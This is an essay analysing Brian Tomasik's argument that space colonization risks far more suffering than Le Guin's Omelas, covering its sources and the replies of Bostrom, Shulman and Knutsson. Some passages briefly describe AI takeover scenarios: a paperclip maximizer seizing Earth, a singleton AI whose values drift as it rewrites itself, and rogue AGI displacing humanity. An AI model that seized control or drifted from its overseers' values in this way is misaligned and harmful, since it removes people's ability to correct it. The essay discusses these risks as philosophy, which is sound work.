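# Brian Tomasik's "Omelas and Space Colonization" and the Problem of Astronomical Suffering

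## Le Guin's story and the ideas behind the essay, 1973 to 2011

In a 1973 short story by the American writer Ursula K. Le Guin, one child in the city of Omelas must live in torment so that everyone else there can live splendidly. Brian Tomasik argued in his 2013 essay *Omelas and Space Colonization* that people who object to Omelas should also doubt whether humanity should settle other planets and star systems. He thought a civilization spread across space would probably contain far more suffering, relative to its happiness, than Omelas does. The colonists he had in mind were mostly "post-humans", the technologically transformed successors of people alive today.

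The debate over this essay is partly about forecasting how much suffering a colonized future would contain, and partly about the value question of whether happiness in some lives can make up for suffering in others. People can agree on either question and still disagree completely on the other.

Tomasik is an American researcher who has published his *Essays on Reducing Suffering* online since 2006. Most of his work concerns the suffering of wild animals and the possibility that artificial minds could suffer. In 2013 he co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, a research group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk.

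### The city and the child

Le Guin's *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* begins with the Festival of Summer in a bright city by the sea. Processions wind through the streets towards a meadow where boys and girls are preparing their horses for a race. The narrator insists that the citizens are intelligent, passionate adults, not simple folk, and that they manage without a king, slaves, soldiers, secret police or the bomb. The narrator lets the reader fill in much of the rest, such as trains, a cure for the common cold or an orgy, but firmly rules out guilt.

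Then the narrator asks whether the reader believes in all this, assumes that the answer is no, and describes one more thing. A child of nearly ten who looks about six is locked in a cellar room about three paces long and two wide. The room also holds a bucket and two mops, and the mops terrify the child. It lives on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day, and it can still remember sunlight and its mother's voice. Sometimes it promises to be good if somebody will let it out, but nobody answers. An essay in Typebar Magazine interprets the child purely as a reply to the reader's assumed disbelief.

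Every citizen knows about the child. Adults usually explain the arrangement to their children between the ages of eight and twelve. If anyone brought the child into the daylight, washed it, fed it and comforted it, the prosperity and delight of Omelas would end that same day. Nobody may speak even one kind word to it. Le Guin writes that helping the child would mean giving up the happiness of thousands for "the chance of the happiness of one". She never explains how a child's misery could produce good harvests.

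Young people who go to see the child often come home in tears or in a rage, and may brood over it for years. Most eventually accept it, telling themselves that the child is by now too damaged to benefit much from freedom. The narrator adds that knowing about the child makes them gentle with other children and gives their music its poignancy. A few do not go home, and each walks alone out of the gates and across the farmland, towards a place that the narrator cannot describe and that may not exist.

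The people who walk away from Omelas personally refuse to live there, but they do not free the child, and the city continues without them. Tomasik was interested in whether such a city should exist in the first place, a question more relevant to someone deciding whether to found it than to someone already living there.

### Where the bargain came from

Le Guin took the idea from the American philosopher and psychologist William James and credited him in her subtitle, "Variations on a Theme by William James." In *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an 1891 address to a philosophy club at Yale, James imagined a world better than every utopia yet proposed. Millions would be happy forever, on the one condition that a "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" lead a life of lonely torture. James wrote that we might feel an impulse to accept the offer, but we would immediately feel how hideous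 it would be to enjoy happiness we had knowingly accepted on those terms.

James used the lost soul to make a narrower point than the example's later fame suggests. He separated the question of where moral feelings come from, which he called psychological, from the question of how to measure goods and ills against each other. The lost soul was part of his answer to the psychological question. He was arguing against the theory that all our moral sentiments grow out of associations with pleasure and relief from pain, and he gave revulsion at such a beneficial bargain as an example of a feeling the theory cannot explain. Someone could accept this argument and still think the bargain good on balance.

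Knapp (1985), in *The Morality of Creation*, compares the story with its sources and reads both James and Le Guin as rejecting the greatest happiness of the greatest number as a moral standard. That seems to me too strong a reading of the passage in James, but Knapp also notices a real difference between the two writers. James assumed that people would recoil, whereas in Omelas nearly everybody stays and the narrator calls the leaving incredible.

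Dostoyevsky used the same bargain in *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), a decade before James. Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, that he is ready to believe in a final harmony that will heal all suffering and make up for it. He still refuses to accept the world, because children suffer and have done nothing to deserve it. In a passage that Knapp quotes, he then asks whether Alyosha would agree to be the architect of a world that made people happy at last if building it meant torturing one small creature to death. Alyosha says he would not. Le Guin said that she had loved Dostoyevsky but had not been able to reread him since she was twenty-five, and had forgotten that he used the idea. Knapp is sceptical, partly because Le Guin turned James's ageless soul back into a child and gave it hunger and filth, much as Ivan does with the children in his examples.

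Ivan's version comes closest to Tomasik's concern. The citizens of Omelas inherit their bargain, but Alyosha has to decide whether to build, just as people can still decide whether to colonize space.

### Three reactions to Omelas

Many readers find the arrangement abhorrent at first and then, on reflection, decide that the city's joy outweighs the child's misery. On this view, dwelling on the child shows scope insensitivity, meaning that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. Tomasik reports that he reacted this way when he read the story in 2006.

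He describes two ways of disagreeing. Egalitarians object that it is unfair for one child to suffer for everyone else, but they would not object if all the citizens suffered a little for their own greater joy. Other readers think that no amount of paradise can outweigh abject misery, whoever bears it. By the time of the essay, Tomasik leaned towards the second view and did not consider equality important. He also agreed with the philosopher Toby Ord that it is unwise to confuse the two objections.

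These views would differ if Omelas let the child go and had every citizen take a turn in the cellar instead, with the total misery staying the same. A reader who weighs joy against misery would see no difference. The egalitarian would no longer object, because everyone now shares the suffering that their happiness depends on. But someone who thinks nothing can outweigh such misery would still object if a single turn in the cellar were bad enough.

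Some people move between these positions. The Typebar Magazine essayist also found Omelas troubling but tolerable as a young philosopher, but came to think the child's suffering was unacceptable after returning to the story as a teacher.

James's wording suggests another objection, which Tomasik does not list. James found it hideous to enjoy happiness "deliberately accepted" in exchange for another person's suffering. Someone can feel this way about taking part in the bargain without having a view on whether a world with Omelas is better than one without it. It is less clear how that feeling applies to space colonization, where nobody chooses a victim.

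### One tortured life and N happy ones

Comparing a world of one tortured life and N happy lives with a world that has nobody in it helps clarify the dispute over outweighing. Let *s* be the badness of the tortured life and *h* the goodness of each happy one.

Classical utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, with both counted on one scale. If a world contains N happy lives, each with value *h*, and one tortured life with value −*s*, its total value is N*h* − *s*, and a classical utilitarian prefers it to an empty world when N is greater than *s*/*h*. If the tortured life is a thousand times as bad as a happy life is good, 1,001 happy lives are enough, so a classical utilitarian would prefer Omelas, which has thousands, to an empty world.

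The break-even point is an exchange rate, meaning the amount of happiness a person requires to accept a given amount of suffering. People can also set exchange rates within a single life, by asking how many years of bliss would persuade them to go through a day of torture. Applying the answer to Omelas requires assuming that it makes no difference whether the same being gets both the suffering and the happiness, which utilitarians generally accept but many of their critics do not.

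Negative-leaning utilitarians agree that happiness counts, but think it takes a very large amount to outweigh severe suffering. In the example, they multiply *s* by a large weight *k*, so the world is worth N*h* − *ks*. If *k* is a million, it takes more than a billion happy lives to outweigh the same tortured life, and Omelas falls far short, though a large enough N would still suffice. A classical utilitarian who thinks torture is a million times worse would do the same arithmetic, so how much the two views differ depends on whether there is any neutral way to measure *s* and *h*.

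On a lexical threshold view, by contrast, no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some severity. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same. If the tortured life lies past the threshold, no value of N is large enough to outweigh it, and the number of happy lives matters only for choosing between worlds with equal amounts of such suffering. A headache lies below the threshold, so happiness can outweigh it.

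Negative utilitarians go further, holding that only reducing suffering matters, or that it always takes priority over adding happiness. Even if the tortured life were replaced with one that contained a single bad headache, they would still prefer the empty world, however large N is.

A million copies of Omelas would contain a million tortured children. For classical and negative-leaning utilitarians, their total value is a million times that of one Omelas, so if one is bad, a million are worse. A different ratio of happy lives to tortured ones could change their verdict.

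### Bostrom's hopes for the future

The hope that Tomasik was answering involves a gigantic N. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space colonization. He started from the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that running a human mind would take about 10¹⁷ per second. That allows 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, so a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss was still over ten trillion potential lives per second.

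Bostrom concluded that whether colonization happens matters much more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million. Existential risk is the risk of an outcome that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Bostrom thought that standard utilitarians should put all their efforts into reducing it, and that many other people should agree, as long as they add up welfare across individuals and do not discount the future too heavily.

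He made an exception for those who care only about people who exist now or will exist in any case. They have to balance safety against speed, since people alive today might die of old age before the benefits arrive. According to the *Astronomical waste* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, later writers have mostly dropped the emphasis on delay and typically use the phrase for the cost of failed or flawed expansion.

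The calculation multiplies an enormous number of lives by the value of an average one, so it works only if that value is positive. Bostrom states this explicitly and calls it a weak assumption. He says people commonly suppose that even present lives are worth living, and that a civilization able to colonize the supercluster could likely provide at least minimally good conditions. But the second reason doesn't establish that such a civilization would provide them. It also concerns the typical life, while someone who holds a lexical threshold view is concerned with the worst lives.

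In *Letter from Utopia*, which he first drafted around 2006, Bostrom (2008) aimed well above minimally good conditions. The piece is a letter to a present-day human from one of that person's possible future selves, who urges three transformations: conquering ageing and death, expanding the powers of the mind, and raising well-being far beyond anything people now feel. The future self says of the bliss in Utopia that "one drop would justify and set right a human life", which implies that a little of it could outweigh a great deal of suffering, at least within one life. Tomasik quotes the future beings' plea from the end of the letter: "Please, help us come into existence!"

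This Utopia has no locked room. The only trace of suffering left is the salt on the cheeks of those who were around before. The letter's writer does warn that suffering has deep roots in the brain, that removing it will take great care, and that "fools will build fools' paradises". But Bostrom doesn't estimate in either piece how many future lives might go badly.

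## Tomasik's forecast that colonization would add suffering, 2011 to 2013

About eighteen months before he wrote about Omelas, Tomasik began working on the estimate that Bostrom had left out. In December 2011 Robert Wiblin, another member of the effective altruism movement, asked for examples of futures containing a great deal of suffering. Tomasik (2011) answered with a short list in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he kept revising and expanding until 2019. For each way that colonization might add suffering, he looked for a matching way that it might reduce suffering, and asked which was more likely to outweigh the other.

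### Wild animals

Tomasik thinks most wild animals die painfully and soon after birth. Colonists could spread them by terraforming, which means changing a planet's atmosphere and chemistry until life can survive there. They could also try directed panspermia, sending microbes to lifeless planets in the hope that ecosystems will eventually evolve. Some people want to spread life for its own sake. In a 2014 essay on the subject, Tomasik discusses Michael Mautner's proposal to fill the galaxy with as much life as possible, measured in kilogram-years. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel estimated in 1973 that even a rocket travelling at a thousandth of the speed of light could reach any target in the galaxy within 100 million years.

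Colonists might instead help animals that already live on other planets, in what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that it would make up for the harm. Nobody has found any alien animals, and most alien life may be closer to bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might object to interfering with alien habitats. Many more planets may also be able to support life than already have it, and sending a capsule of microbes is easier than sending a probe that can reform an ecosystem.

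Tomasik also argues that colonization would probably increase total suffering even if every planet within reach were full of suffering animals and the colonists were determined to help them all. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured much more could run orders of magnitude more intelligent computation than biology does, and unless very little of that computation involved suffering, it would probably add more suffering than the colonists prevented. Much of the forecast depends on this argument, because it applies to almost any rescue the colonists might attempt. The argument itself depends on how much suffering a typical unit of future computation would contain, which nobody knows.

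By Tomasik's account, wild animals probably matter least in the long run. Terraforming would take at least thousands of years, and he expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred, which would not need habitable planets. In a 2019 comment on the forum post *A vision for anthropocentrism to supplant wild animal suffering*, he described terraforming and panspermia as relatively brief preludes to a much longer artificial future.

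### Simulations and subroutines

In that artificial future, post-humans might simulate wild animals for entertainment or out of love for nature. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to work out what sorts of aliens exist. Tomasik imagines them exploring the range of possible minds by running decillions (1 decillion is 10³³) of programs that learn from reward and punishment, some self-aware enough to feel pain. Rival powers might plan wars by simulating them in fine detail, including the combatants.

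Colonization could also reduce suffering if aliens already run such simulations and colonists could get them to be kinder through persuasion or trade. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization, though he admits that people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. But there may be no aliens to persuade. Human descendants would also tend to simulate minds like their own, which he thinks are more likely to be sentient than what a random alien civilization would simulate.

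Suffering subroutines are parts of a larger computer system that suffer while doing useful work for it. An advanced AI might depend on vast numbers of small learning algorithms, which might suffer if they were similar enough to the pain processes in brains. A civilization might use them anyway because they brought profit or power. Tomasik got the idea from Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future. Shulman added that a civilization free from competition could avoid the problem out of humane motives. Colonists might also ask aliens to design their subroutines more humanely, but Tomasik calls this speculative.

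Kindness might not be enough to prevent this kind of suffering. In a later essay, *What are suffering subroutines*, Tomasik imagines a paradise whose simulated inhabitants never have suffering they could report. Their minds might still contain signals that compete to control their actions and lose. The computers running the paradise would also shut down some processes before they finished. Anyone who cares a lot about these signals and processes might estimate future suffering better from the total amount of computation than from how humane the civilization is. Tomasik is undecided about whether simple subroutines deserve a great deal of moral weight or almost none. The forecast therefore depends partly on how suffering is defined, and two people could agree on every computation a future civilization will run but disagree about how much suffering it will contain.

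### Unforeseen developments and option value

Tomasik thinks something unexpected, perhaps a discovery in physics or neuroscience, could easily matter more than anything on his list. Some people see this ignorance as a reason to keep humanity going. Their "option value" argument is that later generations will know more, so they can stop expanding if expansion looks bad, or use their discoveries to reduce suffering if it looks good.

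Tomasik replies that this argument assumes future people will do the right thing. He argues that if somebody discovered an enormous new source of computing power, most people would want to use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Most new powers let people create both more happiness and more suffering, and people usually prefer creating life to preventing it.

Tomasik allowed for exceptions in which colonization would reduce suffering. Researchers might discover that some routine physical process involves suffering and find an easy way to re-engineer it, which most people would support if it didn't reduce their own happiness much. He gave perhaps a 10 per cent chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to see suffering in large parts of the physical universe. In that case, perhaps only an advanced civilization could reduce it.

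Option value is worth something only if the people who hold the option would use it well and have control over what happens, and Tomasik doubted both.

### Whether human values would stay in control

In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described futures in which unrestrained evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He thought the only remedy under some conditions would be a globally coordinated policy to control evolution. Tomasik takes this to require a singleton, a single agent or governing structure that can control what happens throughout a civilization.

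Even a singleton might not preserve human values. It could be an AI with a goal that people would find pointless, its designers could be selfish, or its values could drift as it rewrote itself. Caspar Oesterheld suggested to Tomasik that competition from aliens might push a singleton into building more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals. Tomasik also had no confidence that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He doubted that there is a moral truth, and pointed out that many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

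An AI that displaced humanity would not necessarily reduce suffering. The standard example is a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tomasik argued that if it were intelligent enough to take over the Earth, it would also have reason to do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and would need many intelligent robots to run its mines and factories. It would presumably have less compassion than humans, but also less reason to simulate nature for pleasure. He thought some such AIs might cause more suffering than a friendly AI and others less.

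Shulman gave a reason in 2012 to worry less about competition in space. He imagined two civilizations starting to colonize at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand. Although the Locusts devote no resources to happiness, the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast by waiting to create happy lives until there is little left to claim. Their probes only have to carry an instruction to do so, which might add a billionth to the data on board and slow them by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled ten billion light years.

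Over an infinite distance, even that lag would eventually cause them to lose nearly everything, but the expansion of the universe puts all galaxies beyond a few billion light years out of reach. Probes can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals should mutate far less than genes do.

If Shulman is right, a civilization that values happiness can keep up with one that does not, provided it sets off at the same time with its values built securely into its probes. Tomasik's doubts are mostly about whether it would ever launch such probes. A reader of Shulman's post asked why anyone would build probes to create distant happiness when they would gain nothing from it. Shulman answered that launching the first probes would require mobilizing huge resources, and that people would find it hard to rally around a machine that only copied itself.

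### What the 70 per cent covers

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that colonization by humans or post-humans would cause more suffering than it reduces. In a version from March 2013 he said 75 per cent. Both figures are overall judgements, and he does not calculate them from separate probabilities for each route.

Tomasik's 70 per cent estimate is the probability that colonization would increase total suffering, regardless of how much happiness it created. It includes futures with trillions of blissful lives and only slightly more suffering than there would otherwise have been, so a classical utilitarian could accept the estimate and still strongly support colonization. The remaining 30 per cent is the chance that colonists would prevent at least as much suffering as they caused, for instance by helping aliens. Neither figure measures the size of the increase or reduction.

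Shulman wrote a long rebuttal to a forum version of the essay in December 2012. Tomasik, then a negative-leaning utilitarian, replied that most of its points made no difference to people with that view. He wrote that it would take thousands of years of happy life to persuade him to accept one minute of burning at the stake, a ratio of at least a billion to one. He thought the expected amounts of future pleasure and suffering were much closer, probably within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

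The comparison is loose because it is between lengths of time rather than amounts of pleasure and pain, and a minute at the stake contains far more suffering than a minute of ordinary discomfort. But it shows why Shulman could win the argument about quantities without changing Tomasik's conclusion. Tomasik conceded that the rebuttal had made him think the future was more likely to be good on balance for people who mind burning at the stake less than he does.

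### If aliens would come anyway

Colonization looks better if aliens would otherwise fill the same region of space and treat its inhabitants worse. In Tomasik's example, colonization guided by human compassion scores −0.5, since it causes some suffering, and colonization by aliens scores −1. If humans stay at home and aliens come with probability *P*, the expected score is −*P*, so colonizing is better when *P* is above 0.5.

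This assumes that compassionate humans stay in control. Let *Q* be the probability that they lose it, to an AI with arbitrary goals or to evolutionary pressures, and suppose that the result is then as bad as alien colonization. With *Q* at 0.5, the expected score of colonizing is

(0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −0.5) = −0.75

With *Q* at 0.5, colonizing is now better only if *P* is above 0.75. For other values of *Q* the threshold is (1 + *Q*)/2, so it rises to 0.9 if humans have an 80 per cent chance of losing control. Tomasik thought 0.5 was plausibly too low for *Q*.

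He also found it hard to justify a *P* above 0.75. Despite there being so many stars, nobody has seen any sign of aliens, which suggests that some step between lifeless matter and an interstellar civilization is extremely unlikely. But he acknowledged an argument that future aliens are quite probable, and he named such calculations as a main reason he was unsure whether colonization would be good or bad.

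He then varied how much harm a rogue AI would do, assuming that aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. If such an AI caused no suffering, the threshold for *P* would be 0.5. If it were twice as bad as ordinary alien colonization, the threshold would be about 0.83.

The result depends heavily on scoring the compassionate future at −0.5, which leaves out happiness. Someone who counts happiness might score it at +1. An even chance of losing control then gives colonization an expected score of 0, which is at least as good as leaving the region to aliens, however likely they are to come. Tomasik also questioned the premise that human colonization would be kinder than alien colonization, since minds descended from ours might have more of the experiences we recognize as suffering.

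### Whether pleasure costs as little energy as pain

Shulman's other argument from 2012 was about how much happiness a civilization could produce if it tried. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, he considered computer hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he called "hedonium", and its painful counterpart, "dolorium". The EA Forum's entry on *Hedonium* credits him with introducing the term. By default, he expected the maximum pleasure per joule to equal the maximum pain. Evolution may have made animals' worst pains stronger than their best pleasures, but engineers would not have to reproduce that imbalance.

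This matters because few people would want to build dolorium. Most of the suffering on Tomasik's list would be a by-product of science, work or entertainment, and wouldn't be optimized for pain. In a discussion with readers of his post on colonization, Shulman compared hedonium to carbon offsets, since a passionate minority could use a small amount of it to make up for a much larger number of unpleasant simulations. That would satisfy a classical utilitarian, but not someone who thinks happiness cannot outweigh severe suffering.

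In a reply five years later, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) mainly objected that nobody can assess Shulman's claim without knowing what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He did not argue that pain takes less energy to produce than pleasure. He asked readers to imagine comparing the energy needed to produce a "fearon", a unit of fear, with the energy needed to produce a "pridon", a unit of pride. Philosophers have proposed using the smallest difference that a person can notice as a unit of pleasure or pain, but it is unclear what this would mean for a fish, let alone for futuristic hardware. A machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might not seem to be suffering especially badly.

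Knutsson also pointed out that dolorium might be easier to develop than hedonium even if both took the same energy to run. And hardware that produces the greatest sum of pleasure need not produce the most intense pleasure. The most intense pain could therefore be much stronger than the most intense pleasure even if Shulman were right about energy. A later essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, also questions the symmetry. It suggests that if people are chiefly motivated to satisfy bothersome needs, there may be no pleasure beyond complete contentment, and so none to match the worst suffering.

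Knutsson's objection about units seems right, and it weakens the case for treating symmetry as the default. But it is also a problem for Tomasik, who needed a common measure to predict that future pleasure and suffering would be within a few orders of magnitude of each other.

### Preventing the future or improving it

In a forum essay he was still revising in March 2013, Tomasik wrote that he would press a button to prevent post-humans from colonizing the galaxy. He did not conclude that people should oppose work to prevent human extinction. Such work makes colonization more likely, but it may also make the colonists more humane, because wars and other disasters can leave people frightened, tribal and indifferent to suffering.

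He used nuclear war to show how these effects might balance:

(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

The −0.4 is the expected value of colonization, 0.3 − 0.7. Tomasik gave good colonization a value of +1 and a probability of 30 per cent, and bad colonization a value of −1 and a probability of 70 per cent. The 0.004 is the probability that a nuclear winter would permanently halt technological progress. Multiplying −0.4 by 0.004 gives the expected loss, for someone with his values, from removing that obstacle to colonization.

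The rest of the sum is the benefit. Tomasik supposed that for every nuclear war that permanently halted technology there would be about 40 that civilization survived, and 40 × 0.004 is 0.16. He assumed that avoiding a survivable war would make the future 5 per cent less barbaric on average, for example because the war would carry a 5 per cent risk of turning a future worth −1 into one worth −2. The 0.2 is the probability of colonization, included because a less barbaric civilization would reduce suffering in space only if it colonized space.

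Tomasik admitted that he had chosen the numbers so that the benefit and harm would cancel, though he found them plausible. With 20 survivable wars instead of 40, the benefit would halve and preventing nuclear war would look harmful. He also seems to have overstated the harm. Averting a permanent halt makes colonization possible, but by his own figures colonization would still have only a 0.2 chance of happening. Multiplying the harm by 0.2 as well reduces it to 0.00032, and preventing nuclear war would then look beneficial.

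He soon became less confident in this defence of extinction-risk reduction. On 19 March 2013 he added a note saying he was more worried that people doing such work might be causing astronomical suffering. Later that year, in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he argued that disasters could lead to war and a reckless race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In July 2015 he added that he no longer supported efforts to reduce extinction risks from sources other than AGI, because some of these, such as malicious biotechnology, had a significant chance of killing everyone. He treated AGI separately because most AGIs that wiped out humanity would colonize space themselves. He still said that people like him should never support catastrophes, partly because so many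 others care deeply about preventing them.

Tomasik mainly recommended cooperating with supporters of colonization and trying to make the future better if colonization happens. He thought opponents had only a tiny chance of stopping it, because the people who kept developing the technology would eventually hold most of the world's power. He also saw no acceptable way to stop it. He wrote in the Omelas essay that most people would regard both the collapse of society and a world government that banned technology as dystopian.

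Tomasik thought suffering reducers had better odds if they bargained with supporters of colonization. They could accept colonization in return for safeguards, such as agreements not to spread wildlife or create suffering simulations. The two sides could also agree to stop funding opposing campaigns and give the money to a project they both liked. Tomasik compared this bargaining to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other once but both do better over time by cooperating. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to defect. Tomasik concluded that suffering reducers should not turn on the colonizers first, but could temporarily withdraw cooperation if they got nothing in return.

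Tomasik also favored a bargain because hostility could make "suffering reducer" a term of abuse, and because a bargain would still be worthwhile if he was wrong and colonization reduced suffering. Shulman had urged him to think about cooperating with people who held other values. Tomasik resisted at first but then decided that Shulman was right.

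## The essay of June 2013 and its first critics

In the Omelas essay, Tomasik reduced his forecast to a few sentences and spent most of the space on values. His argument has six steps, though he leaves the second unstated:

1. A city like Omelas should not exist, even though thousands of people are happy there.
2. If the child's suffering is enough to condemn Omelas, similar suffering is enough to condemn any project with a worse ratio of suffering to happiness.
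3. Colonization would greatly increase computing power and the number of minds, and no precaution can make the risk of terrible suffering low enough.
4. The expected ratio of suffering to happiness in a colonized future is far higher than in Omelas.
5. It makes no moral difference that colonists would only be risking this suffering.
6. So anyone who thinks Omelas should not exist ought to reconsider their support for colonization.

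Tomasik also tells readers who are content with Omelas that they should at least have doubts, because a colonized future might contain more suffering than happiness.

### Three claims of different strength

Tomasik predicts in the essay that colonization will probably increase expected suffering and that its ratio of suffering to happiness will be worse than in Omelas. He also sees a "nontrivial chance" that suffering will exceed happiness.

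Total suffering could rise enormously even if the proportion of victims were no higher than in Omelas. If one in a billion of Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people lived as badly as the child, there would be 10²⁹ victims, but they would make up a far smaller share of the population than one child in a city of ten thousand.

How much each forecast matters depends on the reader's values. Someone who thinks happy lives do nothing to make up for tortured ones only needs to know that total suffering would rise. A negative-leaning utilitarian also needs to know the ratio of suffering to happiness. A classical utilitarian would oppose colonization only if suffering exceeded happiness on average across all possible futures, and the claim that there is a nontrivial chance of a bad future is much weaker than that.

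Tomasik argues only for the rise in suffering, and only briefly, on the grounds that more computing power means more ability to create suffering. He makes a fuller case in his earlier essay, where he lists ways suffering could arise. Even the 70 per cent probability he gave there isn't quite enough to show that expected suffering would rise, because expected suffering depends on amounts as well as probabilities. If colonization had a 70 per cent chance of adding one unit of suffering and a 30 per cent chance of removing three, it would reduce expected suffering by 0.2 units. He asserts the other two forecasts without estimating the amount of suffering or happiness.

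### Why happiness elsewhere might not help

Tomasik begins his argument about values with a news report about a 16-year-old girl in south-eastern Turkey whose relatives buried her alive for talking to boys. A postmortem found soil in her lungs and stomach. He asks readers to imagine being her as she tries to breathe, and says other people's enjoyment does not compensate for such an experience. He chose a single victim because people feel less when the numbers are large. He thinks many humane futures could still contain astronomically more experiences this bad than Earth does today.

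The example gives good reason to think the worst suffering is extremely bad, but it doesn't show that no number of happy lives could outweigh it. A reader who has just imagined suffocating may not be in the best position to judge that.

Tomasik then asks why people who would not torture someone to create new happy people would let "natural and social forces" do it for them. Many people would answer that torturing someone is morally different from risking that someone will suffer. For example, parents know that any child might have a terrible life, but few people think having a child is like torturing one.

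He also draws on the philosopher Christopher Belshaw, who argues that it is bad for wild animals that they exist. Belshaw thinks most animals lack the psychological unity that makes a person the same individual over time. On this view, an animal in pain today is effectively a different being from the animal that enjoys itself tomorrow, so the pleasure of one cannot justify the pain of the other, and even a single animal's life raises the problem of Omelas.

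Tomasik rejects many of Belshaw's premises but agrees with his conclusion that no amount of pleasure can justify inflicting or permitting future pain. Without those premises, it is hard to see what supports the conclusion. Taken literally, the conclusion would also rule out a painful visit to the dentist.

Tomasik finds a closer parallel to colonization in process theology, in which God has limited power and can only push the world in better directions. He compares humanity's position towards the far future with this God's position towards creation. The theologian David Ray Griffin holds that God could have left the primal chaos undisturbed, and is therefore responsible for starting a process that allowed more intense suffering as well as more intense joy. Griffin thinks the good outweighs the evil. John Hick replies that God may find creation good on balance, but that the starving and the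 victims of Auschwitz can hardly be expected to agree.

This parallel improves on Omelas in one way, because God and the colonists both decide whether to begin. But Hick's reply addresses whether the victims could accept the bargain. It leaves open whether the world is better than nothing, and he allows that God might be right about the total.

In an appendix, Tomasik argues that people who never exist neither lose anything nor suffer, so creating joyful people is not urgent, especially if doing so also creates suffering. He asks readers to think of the 1.4 million pigs buried alive in South Korea in 2011. He then asks whether we should use our resources to prevent such suffering or to create happy individuals to "compensate" for it, and whether we would bury the pigs ourselves to create those individuals.

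Most people would probably rather save the pigs. But this shows only that preventing agony comes first, and a classical utilitarian could agree if saving the pigs did more good. Having to bury the pigs oneself makes the choice feel worse, but Tomasik says the outcomes are the same.

He had similarly written in *Am I NLU or NU?*, a March 2013 forum thread about negative-leaning and negative utilitarianism, that he did not think it important to create heaven from nothing. A user called Hedonic Treader argued there that pain is finite because neurons fire at finite rates, so its moral badness should be finite too. But a lexical threshold view only requires refusing to trade beyond some point, which is possible even if pain is finite. Hedonic Treader would personally accept a day in hell for a large enough reward, but would not force the same trade on anyone else. Colonization would impose that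 trade on people who had never agreed to it.

### Whether people want artificial general intelligence

Tomasik guessed that perhaps 90 per cent of people had no strong opinion on whether humanity ever develops AGI. He thought most would prefer to halt progress towards it if they realized that it might kill or displace their grandchildren. Americans, at least, no longer seem indifferent to AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and only 16 per cent were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI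 under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). These polls measured opinion on the pace of AI, not on AGI, and did not measure how strongly people held their views. The results are consistent with Tomasik's guess that many people would accept slower progress, but he saw no acceptable way to stop it. He thought that even a friendly world government that prevented AGI would probably collapse or be overthrown eventually.

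### How well the comparison holds

Tomasik considers the objection that the child in Omelas is certain to suffer, whereas colonists would only be taking a risk. He grants that post-humans could in theory eliminate all suffering, and that if they failed it would be an accident. But he points out that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either. They cannot have their paradise without the child's suffering, just as colonists cannot have theirs without the risk.

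This answers the objection about motives, but not the one about probability. Unlike the citizens of Omelas, colonists can hope for a future without victims. Tomasik could have given a stronger reply based on scale. Suppose that colonists settle a million star systems, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a life like the child's. On average there would be a thousand such lives, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰. But this reply works only if the risks are independent, and under a singleton they might not be, because the same government could protect everyone or fail everywhere.

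The child's misery is also the means to the city's happiness, while most of the suffering Tomasik expects in space would be a side effect. Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone as a means than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect, a principle called the doctrine of double effect. A reader who objects to Omelas because the citizens use the child need not object in the same way to colonists whose terraformed planets fill with starving animals. So Tomasik goes too far when he says his argument applies regardless of why someone finds Omelas repugnant. It works best for people who object to the misery itself. Suffering subroutines are the closest match to the child, since they would suffer while doing work that benefits everyone else.

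In another respect, the comparison understates the case against colonization. The citizens of Omelas already exist and would lose their happiness if they freed the child. Most of the people who would enjoy a colonized future do not exist yet, and on Tomasik's view they would lose nothing if they never did.

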